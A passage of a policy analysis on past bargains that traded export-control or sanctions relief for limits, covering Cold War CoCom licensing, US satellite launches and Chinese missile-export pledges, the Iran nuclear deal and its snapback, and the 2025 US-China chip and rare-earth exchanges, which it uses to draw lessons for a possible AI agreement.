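The easing of export controls took place mostly outside these negotiations. In a review of disputed licences, GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) found that licensing officials in the 1970s knew the White House favoured technology trade as a tool of policy towards Moscow. (GAO, the General Accounting Office, audited the government for Congress.)

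The most notorious licence allowed the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont to export its machines for grinding precision ball bearings. The gyroscopes in missile guidance systems need small, very accurate bearings. The Commerce Department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 but approved them in 1972. Critics later claimed that the machines had enabled the Soviet Union to put MIRVs on its missiles. Sutton's polemic against Western trade with the Soviet Union, *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, includes American ball bearings in its chapter on the Soviet missile threat.

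GAO's account doesn't name the company, but the details match. Shortly before Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972, a committee of government agencies unanimously recommended that Commerce refuse the licences. After he returned, officials reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection, and the committee reversed itself without much discussion.

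The critics were right that the government knew the risk. According to GAO, every reviewing official understood that the machines would probably do much to relieve a Soviet shortage of bearings for military use. Under Nixon's stated policy, the existence of foreign suppliers could not justify an export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. The Defense Department never addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling.

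It is much less clear that the machines changed Soviet missiles. Washington had recently tried and failed to get CoCom to control such equipment, and Switzerland was not a member, so a refusal might only have sent the order to a Swiss company. The claim about MIRVs is especially weak. The Soviet Union began flight-testing them in 1973, so its engineers had started work on them well before the licence. The machines could still have made good guidance systems easier to mass-produce, but GAO did not trace any bearings made with them to a missile.

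The US government could not have recalled the machines once they were in Soviet factories. In another case GAO described, the Commerce Department licensed an American company in 1978 to give the Soviet Union the technology for advanced metal coatings, which also had uses in military jet engines. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the government suspended the licences and then revoked them, based on essentially the same information it had used to approve them. By then the company had handed over all the technical data and part of the training, but most of the related production equipment was still in the United States, so the government could still block its export.

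### How much the embargo slowed Soviet technology

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, the leading historian of CoCom, traces how the allies coordinated their controls in his book *Economic Containment*. In a later article, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge the embargo against two possible aims. If the aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, they conclude that the embargo clearly failed. If it was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, they think the controls plausibly helped, at least when the allies coordinated them well. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo "probably" was an important constraint on Soviet military development.

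Few estimates give the embargo's effect in years. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own work, and his figure covers the whole lead, including an unknown part that the controls did not cause. A 1986 CIA report put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one. According to Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the report called export controls only "possibly" a factor and attributed the gap more to Soviet production and management.

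Most of these writers agree that the Soviet economy did more to hold back Soviet technology than CoCom did. Merton gives the example of 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold to the Soviet Union. Years later, a 1975 survey found that many of them were unused and that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. In *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Gustafson (1981) argued that such internal obstacles mattered far more than any embargo the West could devise. The exception was military industry, where Soviet engineers were skilled enough to learn from what they imported, so by his reasoning the grinding machines deserved far more scrutiny than the photocopiers.

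The embargo probably widened the gap a little, but nobody knows by how much. It did not remove the Soviet Union's incentive to compete. The Soviets responded with smuggling and espionage, and they kept building weapons that NATO had to take seriously.

Lind and Mastanduno also find that the controls tended to expand. In 1976, a Defense Department task force argued that the government should restrict design and manufacturing know-how because it mattered more than finished products. The task force wanted controls even on ordinary commercial computers, because their use would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington urged its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers. Allies that had agreed to restrict military technology but wanted other trade to continue resented such demands.

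### Why trade and missiles stayed apart

Nixon could negotiate the missile limits in SALT I directly with Brezhnev, but he needed the consent of every CoCom member to relax the embargo. He also needed Congress's approval to lower tariffs on Soviet goods, and Senator Henry Jackson wanted the Soviet Union to grant more exit visas in return. CoCom's informality would also have made it very awkward to write its restrictions into a treaty. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it in public.

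Relief from American export controls was also worth less to Moscow because it could buy advanced technology from American allies. Gustafson calculated that American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union in 1979 totaled $183 million, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery the Soviet Union bought from West Germany, France and Japan combined. When Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in 1978, a French company eventually won the contract. A cap on missiles also would not have removed NATO's original reason for the embargo, the size of the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces.

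Keeping trade separate from arms control protected the missile agreements. The trade agreement collapsed in January 1975, but the arms talks continued and led to SALT II. In 1980 Washington could suspend technology licences without breaking any promise about missiles, and both governments kept observing the SALT limits.

It also meant that denial ended without securing any limits on Soviet weapons. The United States proposed changes to CoCom's lists in May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and the members disbanded the committee in 1994. American presidents waived the Jackson–Vanik amendment for Russia every year from 1994, but it was still law in January 2012, when Russia's foreign minister threatened to withhold Russia's new trade commitments from the United States until Congress repealed it (The Moscow Times, 2012).

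The United States missed a chance to bargain over the grinding machines because it handled export licensing separately from arms control. SALT I had left missile accuracy unrestricted. A few months later, American officials licensed the machines, which they expected to relieve a Soviet shortage of military bearings, and there is no sign that they asked for any limit on missiles in return.

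## American satellite launches and Chinese missile exports, 1988–2002

In September 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let American companies send satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. Over the next fourteen years Washington repeatedly cut off this business and restored it, mainly to stop China from helping Pakistan acquire missiles. In return, China promised not to sell certain types of missiles abroad, though it could still build as many as it liked. Relief therefore secured a use limit, at least on paper, whereas the Cold War embargo had secured no limit on Soviet weapons.

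### How Washington linked missiles to satellites

The promises referred to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines dating from 1987 for exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Category I consists of complete missiles of this class, their major subsystems and the facilities that produce them, and members are supposed to refuse almost all such exports. Category II consists of components and materials. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, notes that the regime has no legal authority. But American law requires the government to penalise foreign companies that knowingly trade in listed items for Category I missiles in countries outside the regime, unless the president waives the penalties. China was outside the regime. The missile in dispute was the M-11, a Chinese short-range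 ballistic missile that Washington suspected China of sending to Pakistan, whole or in parts.

Satellite launches became part of the bargaining because sending an American-built satellite to a Chinese launch site is an export that needs an American licence, even if an Australian or Swedish company owns the satellite. American companies still won 76 per cent of the world's orders for large commercial communications satellites in 1997, by their trade association's count, so China could hardly run a launch business without American licences. According to *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology, the two governments signed an agreement in December 1988 to safeguard American technology at the launch sites. In January 1989 they agreed that China could launch nine American-built satellites through 1994, at prices "on a par" with Western competitors.

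After Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but allowed the president to waive the suspension in the national interest. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects. Satellite licences let officials approve or delay each sale separately, as chip licences do today.

The Chinese organisations that sold satellite launches also built missiles, so a ban on launching American satellites on Chinese rockets hurt the people Washington wanted to influence. The ban deprived them of customers more than inputs, so it was denial only in a loose sense. Restrictions on American parts for China's own satellites fit the term better.

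### The sanctions of 1991 and the promise of 1992

On 30 April 1991 Bush refused a licence for American parts for a Chinese satellite, the Dongfanghong-3, because of "serious proliferation concerns". A month later he announced sanctions on China for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan. From June, the United States refused licences for high-speed computers, missile technology and satellites bound for Chinese rockets. Bush exempted Australian and Swedish satellites that he had cleared on 30 April.

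Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing in November, and the Chinese foreign ministry then issued a vague statement that China "intends to abide" by the MTCR. In February 1992 China promised to follow the regime's guidelines once Washington lifted the sanctions. Bush waived them on 23 March. In September he cleared five more satellite projects for launch in China, as well as the parts for the Dongfanghong-3.

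China therefore got everything Washington had withheld, but its own restraint may have lasted only eight months. According to Kan, China may have supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles or related technology in November 1992, possibly in retaliation for Bush's decision that September to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. If so, China's promise also depended on American arms sales to Taiwan, which the bargain did not cover.

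### The sanctions of 1993 and the joint statement of 1994

On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped M-11 equipment, though not complete missiles, to Pakistan, and imposed two-year sanctions on 11 Chinese defence and aerospace organisations. American companies began lobbying against the sanctions within two days. Norman Augustine, the chairman of Martin Marietta, wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions made American companies look like unreliable suppliers. The State Department argued that the sanctions blocked all satellite exports to China, while the Commerce Department argued that they blocked none.

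Clinton compromised in November by allowing the export of two satellites controlled by the Commerce Department but not five controlled by the State Department. In January 1994 his administration exempted commercial communications satellites, which helped three satellites get licences. China thus regained part of the business nine months before it promised anything in return. Substantive negotiations began only in September 1994, according to the State Department's *Joint U.S.-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994).

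Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen signed a joint statement on 4 October, published with their remarks in *The U.S. and China* (Christopher and Qian 1994). The United States would first lift the 1993 sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller can advertise a heavy warhead and a range just under 300 kilometres for a missile that can exceed that range. The phrase "inherently capable" closed this loophole by covering missiles according to what they could do. The flat ban was also stricter than the MTCR, which asks its members only for a strong presumption against such sales. The American waiver took effect on 1 November.

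The ministers described the agreement differently. Christopher called it a "global and verifiable" ban, but the joint statement contains no means of verification. Qian presented it as repeating China's promise of March 1992. He did not mention the M-11, which American officials meant the wording to cover, and the missile is not named in the statement. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reports that Christopher also said the ban covered components. The text covers only missiles, and the State Department acknowledged that it still had to work towards a Chinese commitment on other missile-related exports.

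That omission was serious because the United States had imposed the sanctions over shipments of equipment but lifted them in return for a promise about complete missiles. China could have repeated those shipments without violating the new ban. The United States could still have punished them under its own law, somewhat like a snapback, but only after officials had gathered enough evidence and decided to act on it.

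Washington also left unclear what else China had accepted. In a 1996 fact sheet, the State Department described China as committed to both the MTCR's guidelines and its annex, the list of controlled items. According to Kan, a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress that China accepted the guidelines but not the annex.

### What Chinese rocket engineers learned from launch accidents

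In March 1995 the two governments agreed that China could launch up to 11 more satellites into geostationary orbit. By then American officials also worried that the launches might be improving Chinese missiles. The Long March 2, 3 and 4 rockets, which carried most of the satellites, used the same boosters as China's DF-5 intercontinental missile. The CIA compared satellite rockets with intercontinental missiles in 11 categories of technology and equipment. It classed six as the same, four as similar, and only one, the warhead, as unique to missiles.

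Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites exploded in January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes had built the first satellite and Loral the second. Insurers wanted to know the causes before they covered more launches. According to the Defense Department, Hughes worked closely with Chinese engineers on the first accident and showed them serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the rocket's nose cone. A Commerce Department licensing officer had approved releasing Hughes's report on the accident to China without consulting the State or Defense departments.

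Loral chaired a committee, which included Hughes, to review the second accident. Its members met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, interviewed over 100 engineers and other technical staff, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. They confirmed the Chinese finding of an electrical fault in the guidance system. The committee gave China a report before Loral had consulted the State Department. Loral later admitted that this was contrary to its own policies.

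In June 1998, after newspapers reported a criminal investigation of the two companies, the House of Representatives created a committee of five Republicans and four Democrats under Christopher Cox. The committee approved its report unanimously that December and released a declassified version in May 1999. It found that Hughes and Loral had passed on missile design information and know-how without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable. It also judged that China could adapt the guidance system from the 1996 rocket for the DF-31, a mobile intercontinental missile then in development. The main concern in a government review that the committee cited was that Chinese engineers had seen how Western companies diagnose faults, a skill they could apply to any rocket.

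Loral replied that its employees had broken no law and harmed no security interest, but conceded that "mistakes were made". John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that Long March rockets posed different engineering problems from the missiles because they were longer, flexed more in flight and had bigger nose cones. Admiral Joseph Prueher, the American commander in the Pacific, thought that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". The Cox Committee itself rejected a popular accusation that Motorola had taught China to design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket. Critics saw such a device as a step towards missiles with several warheads.

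The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of May 1999 is the most persuasive of these assessments. The committee found no evidence that American technology had gone into the missiles China had already deployed, and judged that help from other foreign suppliers was probably more important. But it concluded that the launch campaigns had given China information it could use to improve its present and future missiles. The Clinton administration agreed that the risk lay in future missiles.

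China reported 27 consecutive successful launches from October 1996 to the end of 2002. That record is consistent with the charge that American advice made the rockets more reliable, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was due to the Americans. Another launch had failed in August 1996, after both reviews, and China attributed its failures to poor quality control in its own industry. American officials could stop future launches, but that would not undo what Chinese engineers had learned. Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making subsidiary in 2000, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development.

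### Congress takes over

In 1996 Clinton moved satellite licensing from the State Department to the more export-friendly Commerce Department. Congress moved it back in 1998, effective March 1999. The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China altogether. The final law did not go that far, but it required the president to certify before each export of missile equipment or technology, such as satellite fuel, that it would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or rockets. Companies also needed a separate licence to investigate a failed launch. Clinton signed the law but said he "strongly opposed" moving the licensing.

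The change made it harder for Clinton to offer China more launches. In March 1998 his adviser Gary Samore had proposed a much larger exchange. The United States would support Chinese membership of the MTCR, waive the Tiananmen sanctions for all future launches and raise the launch quota, and in return China would cooperate further on missile exports. At a summit that June, China declined to join the regime but said it was "actively studying" the idea. Congress then recorded its opposition to any blanket waiver. In February 1999 the administration refused Hughes permission to export a $450 million satellite system because the Chinese military might use it.

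### The pledge of 2000 and the sanctions of 2001

The CIA reported that Chinese organisations had increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in the first half of 1999. In February 2000 Washington stopped processing applications for satellite launches in China. An American official told Wagner that the purpose was to press China to restrain its missile exports (*Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation*, 2001).

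*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that Clinton and Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, approved a deal in Brunei in November after months of negotiation. Both governments announced their parts on 21 November. China said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop MTCR-class missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It promised to publish a list of missile-related goods, including those with civilian uses, that companies could export only with a licence. The pledge therefore covered the components and assistance that the 1994 ban had left out.

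In exchange, Washington waived the sanctions that US law required for past Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran. It also resumed processing launch licences, without promising to approve any, and agreed to discuss extending the 1995 launch agreement. The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, said that the transfers to Pakistan included Category I items, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). He gave no dates, so his statement does not show whether China had broken the 1994 ban. The United States sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients instead, although Boucher conceded that this would have "very limited economic effect" because both countries were already under US sanctions. He added that the waiver did not apply to future transfers.

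By the following summer American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. *The Washington Times*, citing intelligence officials, reported 12 Chinese shipments of missile technology to Pakistan since the start of 2001, including parts for the Shaheen missiles. China called the report a fabrication, and Pakistan's foreign secretary denied that his country had received any missile technology from China in recent years. Talks on 23 August did not settle the dispute. On 1 September the State Department announced two-year sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending Category II items to Pakistan.

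These sanctions stopped all satellite exports to China's space industry, although Wagner describes the company as privately owned. The Helms Amendment extended the sanctions to Chinese government activities in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft. George W. Bush could have waived them but did not. The launch agreement expired at the end of 2001, and new sanctions on the arms manufacturer NORINCO in September 2003 blocked satellite exports for another two years.

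### Changes in exports and changes on paper

China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, 21 months after promising them, with a control list modelled on the MTCR's. The sanctions of 2001 were still in force, so Beijing did not get its satellite business back in return. Jiang was due to meet Bush that October and may have wanted to remove a source of friction first. The rules gave Chinese officials a published legal basis for refusing exports, which they had previously lacked. It is much less clear how often they used it.

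Actual exports seem to have changed in kind more than they declined. Kan describes a shift from hardware towards technical assistance, whose purpose is harder to establish, while the recipients became better able to build missiles themselves. The American promises of relief may have discouraged sales of complete missiles, but countries learning to make their own also had less reason to buy them, so the shift might have happened without any bargain. In January 2003, five months after the rules appeared, the Congressional Research Service (2003) still cited American intelligence reports that called China a "key supplier" of weapons technology. Some of that evidence probably predated the rules, but the Obama administration later imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations for weapons proliferation on 18 occasions. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, and the regime's members had still not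 admitted it in 2015.

The American half of the exchange was also worth less than it looked. China made four commercial satellite launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years. In November 2000 Washington offered to resume processing licences, but the launches had already stopped and the offer did not restart them. China therefore had little launch income to lose by letting shipments to Pakistan continue, and American officials had less leverage than in 1991.

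The restrictions hurt American satellite makers too. Their trade association said their share of world orders for large commercial satellites fell from 76 per cent in 1997 to 45 per cent in 2000, and blamed the return of licensing to the State Department. Weak demand worldwide may explain some of the lost sales, but it does not explain why European companies gained so much of the market. In October 2001 China's state aerospace company signed a memorandum with Alcatel of France, which would supply parts for a new Chinese communications satellite.

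## The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015: limits in exchange for sanctions relief

In 2015 Iran accepted numerical limits on its own nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. This went much further than China's promise to restrict its missile exports. Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, in Vienna on 14 July with the E3/EU+3 (Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union). The limits and the relief took effect together in January 2016, and the United States withdrew in May 2018.

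### What Iran gave up

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising this share. The negotiators judged limits by their effect on **breakout time**, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, by a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), puts that amount at about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 per cent. Iran would still have to turn this material into a working weapon.

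| | Before the agreement | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | nearly 20,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | enough for 8 to 10 bombs if enriched further | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | almost 20 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | enriching uranium | no enrichment | 15 years |
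| Breakout time (American estimate) | 2 to 3 months | at least a year | about 10 years |

Iran could enrich uranium only with IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least efficient model. Iran also agreed to rebuild its reactor at Arak so that the reactor could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other possible bomb material. It would build no other heavy-water reactors for 15 years. IAEA inspectors would monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25.

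A rough calculation gives nearly the same breakout time as the American estimate. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 27 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,200 units, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Iran would already have done about 900 of those units in producing the permitted stockpile, and an IR-1 does roughly 0.9 units a year. The permitted machines would therefore need

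(5,200 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.94 years,

or about 11 months. The formula also shows why the negotiators capped the stockpile as well as the machines. Nearly two-thirds of the work of reaching 90 per cent is already done at 3.67 per cent, so a country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has a long head start.

Iran gave up material and equipment it already had, whereas the United States, in SALT I and the ABM Treaty, had mostly given up weapons it was not going to build. By 16 January 2016, according to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, Iran had shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kilograms) of enriched uranium and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges. It had also taken out the core vessel of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete.

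### What Iran received

Most of the relief concerned oil and finance. The European Union ended its sanctions on Iranian oil, banking, insurance and shipping. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for doing business in those areas. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran, though the United States made exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food. The Security Council ended seven earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme.

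Lifting sanctions on oil sales, like reopening China's satellite launch business, was relief only in a loose sense. The restrictions on nuclear technology, which were denial in the strict sense, mostly stayed in place. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the agreement, required the Council's case-by-case approval for most sales of listed nuclear goods to Iran for ten years. Iran could therefore earn much more from trade without gaining unrestricted access to equipment that would have helped it exceed the limits.

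The agreement scheduled sanctions relief in three stages. The main economic sanctions ended in January 2016, once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps. The European Union was to drop its remaining nuclear-related sanctions on particular people and goods in October 2023, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The Security Council was to take Iran's nuclear program off its agenda in October 2025.

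The European Union promised to "terminate" the main provisions of its sanctions regulation, while the United States promised to "cease the application" of its sanctions laws through presidential waivers. The American laws stayed in force, and the administration did not have to ask Congress to change them until the second stage. A later president could therefore bring back most American sanctions without new legislation.

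### How snapback worked

The Security Council had imposed its sanctions with Russian and Chinese votes. If it lifted them and Iran then cheated, either country could veto new ones. Snapback was meant to remove that risk:

1. A party that thought another was breaking the agreement complained to a joint commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to settle the dispute.
2. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. A three-member board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period, and the commission had five days to consider it.
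3. If the complaining party was still dissatisfied and thought the breach significant, it could notify the Security Council.
4. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
5. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. *Iran Sanctions, UN Security Council Resolution 2231, and the Path to Snapback* (2025), published by the American security policy institute JINSA, points out that the member would not need any other member's support. Embargoes on conventional arms and missiles would also return, even though they had expired in 2020 and 2023 respectively.

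The mechanism for restoring UN sanctions had several limits. It expired in October 2025 along with the resolution, and it did not apply to contracts that companies had already signed in line with the agreement. It restored all the earlier sanctions at once, which made it a poor response to a small breach. Iran had also stated that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying.

The penalty at the Security Council also applied only to Iran. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the joint commission, but the Council could only bring back sanctions on Iran. Iran's real remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, and it stated in the agreement that it would consider itself entitled to do so if American sanctions returned.

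### What each side could take back

Washington could restore its sanctions without the other parties' agreement. Most large foreign companies valued access to the American market and banking system more than trade with Iran, so the threat of losing that access was enough to deter them from trading with Iran. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had been able to buy from Western Europe what the United States refused to sell. Western Europe was much less help to Iran, because European governments' continued support for the agreement did little to keep European companies in the country.

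Some of Iran's concessions were easier to reverse than others. Iran could not easily undo the filling of the Arak reactor vessel with concrete. It could replace the uranium it had shipped out, but only by enriching more. The surplus centrifuges were a weaker concession because Iran stored them under IAEA monitoring instead of destroying them. Before the final deal, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) had objected to storing the surplus. American estimates of breakout time assumed that Iran would not bring more machines into operation for a year after expelling the inspectors, and the paper argued that dismantling the surplus could ensure this.

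Iran also kept its engineers and their knowledge. The agreement let Iran add to that knowledge through research with four types of more advanced centrifuge, as long as the research did not accumulate enriched uranium. After eight and a half years, Iran could test two of those types, with up to 30 machines of each.

The United States had the advantage at first because it could restore sanctions faster than Iran could enrich uranium. But sanctions could not reverse what Iran learned from running better centrifuges, and Iran's nuclear program could eventually advance beyond its earlier level.

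### From withdrawal to war

Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. The encyclopedia article *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* reports that the IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance then and did so again in February 2019. For a year, therefore, Iran kept to the agreed limits even though the United States had restored its sanctions.

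On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would suspend parts of the agreement, and threatened to go further in 60 days unless it got protection from American sanctions. In July it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, then began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. By the arithmetic used above, uranium enriched to 60 per cent has had about 98 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

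The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. In a letter to the Security Council (United Nations, 2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to start the process. Most of the Council disagreed, and the attempt failed.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate safeguards obligations because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The inspectors left at the end of the month. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

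Britain, France and Germany started snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause would have expired. On 19 September, the resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions, so nobody had to use a veto, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded all the agreement's limits. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay for diplomacy, which the Council rejected on 26 September, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans and restrictions on missile development and nuclear technology (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security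 Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*).

Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but Russia and China have obstructed their enforcement. Both say the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025. They rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor violations, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The Security Council's sanctions committee had no chair and could not operate. Snapback was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions, but the design did not protect the bodies that monitor compliance with them.

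Snapback did not bring Iran back within the limits either. On 9 September 2025, the IAEA and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian version of an IAEA report. Inspectors had already lost access to the bombed sites before snapback.

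The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon fell apart over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The two sides also disagreed about relief. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Washington tied the release of frozen Iranian money to future commitments, while Tehran said some of the money and some sanctions relief had already come through. The JCPOA had avoided this dispute by making the first relief simultaneous with verified steps by Iran.

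On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that in November inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency could not rule out diversion of the material from peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) adds that vehicles were regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to store its most enriched uranium. On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal.

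### A cap or a postponement

Defenders of the agreement say it capped Iran's programme for as long as the parties kept to it, and the inspection record supports them. Iran stayed within the main limits from January 2016 until mid-2019, and began its announced breaches only after a year without US sanctions relief. It is hard to argue from this sequence that Iran was merely waiting for a chance to break out.

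Critics say that the agreement only postponed the problem. They can cite its text, which describes the limits as "initial" and foresees a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial enrichment programme. Barack Obama acknowledged that some restrictions would end after 15 years and that the breakout time would shrink again, according to KPBS's *Obama* (2015). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* set the danger point at a breakout time of about four weeks. By the calculation above, while the stockpile cap lasted, Iran would need about 12 times the permitted number of IR-1s to reach that point, or far fewer advanced centrifuges. The stockpile cap would also end after 15 years.

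The two accounts conflict less than their supporters suggest, because a temporary cap is a form of delay. They disagree mainly about what would have happened when the limits expired, and because the agreement collapsed, there is no direct evidence on that. Iran raised its enrichment level from 3.67 to 60 per cent in under two years, which shows how quickly it could move once it stopped complying. But it was responding to American sanctions and, by 2021, to sabotage at its main enrichment plant, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would have done after years of uninterrupted trade.

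The timing somewhat supports the agreement's defenders. If all parties had kept the agreement, the ceiling on centrifuges would have ended in early 2026, but Iran's enriched uranium would have been limited to 300 kilograms and 3.67 per cent enrichment until early 2031. Instead, Iran had accumulated its stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium by mid-2025. The critics were right that the agreement left Iran able to resume its programme, but the American withdrawal led it to do so years earlier.

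### Unequal parties

The JCPOA is a limited guide to bargains between great powers because only one side accepted limits on its capabilities. Iran had no nuclear weapons and had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire any. Five of the six countries negotiating with Iran had nuclear weapons, and none agreed to limit its own. They aimed to keep Iran well short of a fixed threshold. Two powers competing over AI would each worry about what the other was building, and neither would readily accept a limit that bound it alone.

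Iran also had little it could withhold from the United States in 2015. Its main leverage was the nuclear programme itself, so when Washington broke the agreement, Iran responded by enriching more uranium. China can respond to American restrictions with restrictions of its own. Iran gained similar leverage only in 2026, when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil supplies. The closure let Iran hurt the American economy without enriching uranium, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections.

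The kind of relief also matters. Iran received access to oil markets and banks, while most restrictions on nuclear equipment stayed. Relief from chip controls would give China more chips, the input that a limit on compute would cap. A bargain closer to Iran's would ease tariffs or other trade barriers in return for limits on AI and leave the chip controls in place.

Snapback would be harder to copy in an AI agreement between the United States and China. It relied on UN sanctions that the Security Council had imposed on Iran before the 2015 agreement. The Council has imposed none on China, which could veto them. A US-China snapback clause could therefore restore only the two governments' own restrictions, which each can already bring back without the other's consent.

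## Chips and minerals, 2025–2026: restrictions traded for restrictions

In the spring of 2025 and again that autumn, the United States and China each imposed new restrictions on the other and then eased them in return for similar relief. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the second exchange in Busan, South Korea, and it now runs until January 2027.

### The H20 and the first exchange

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced very high tariffs on imports from most of the world. China responded by requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country, and shipments slowed immediately. The same month, Washington restricted exports of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China.

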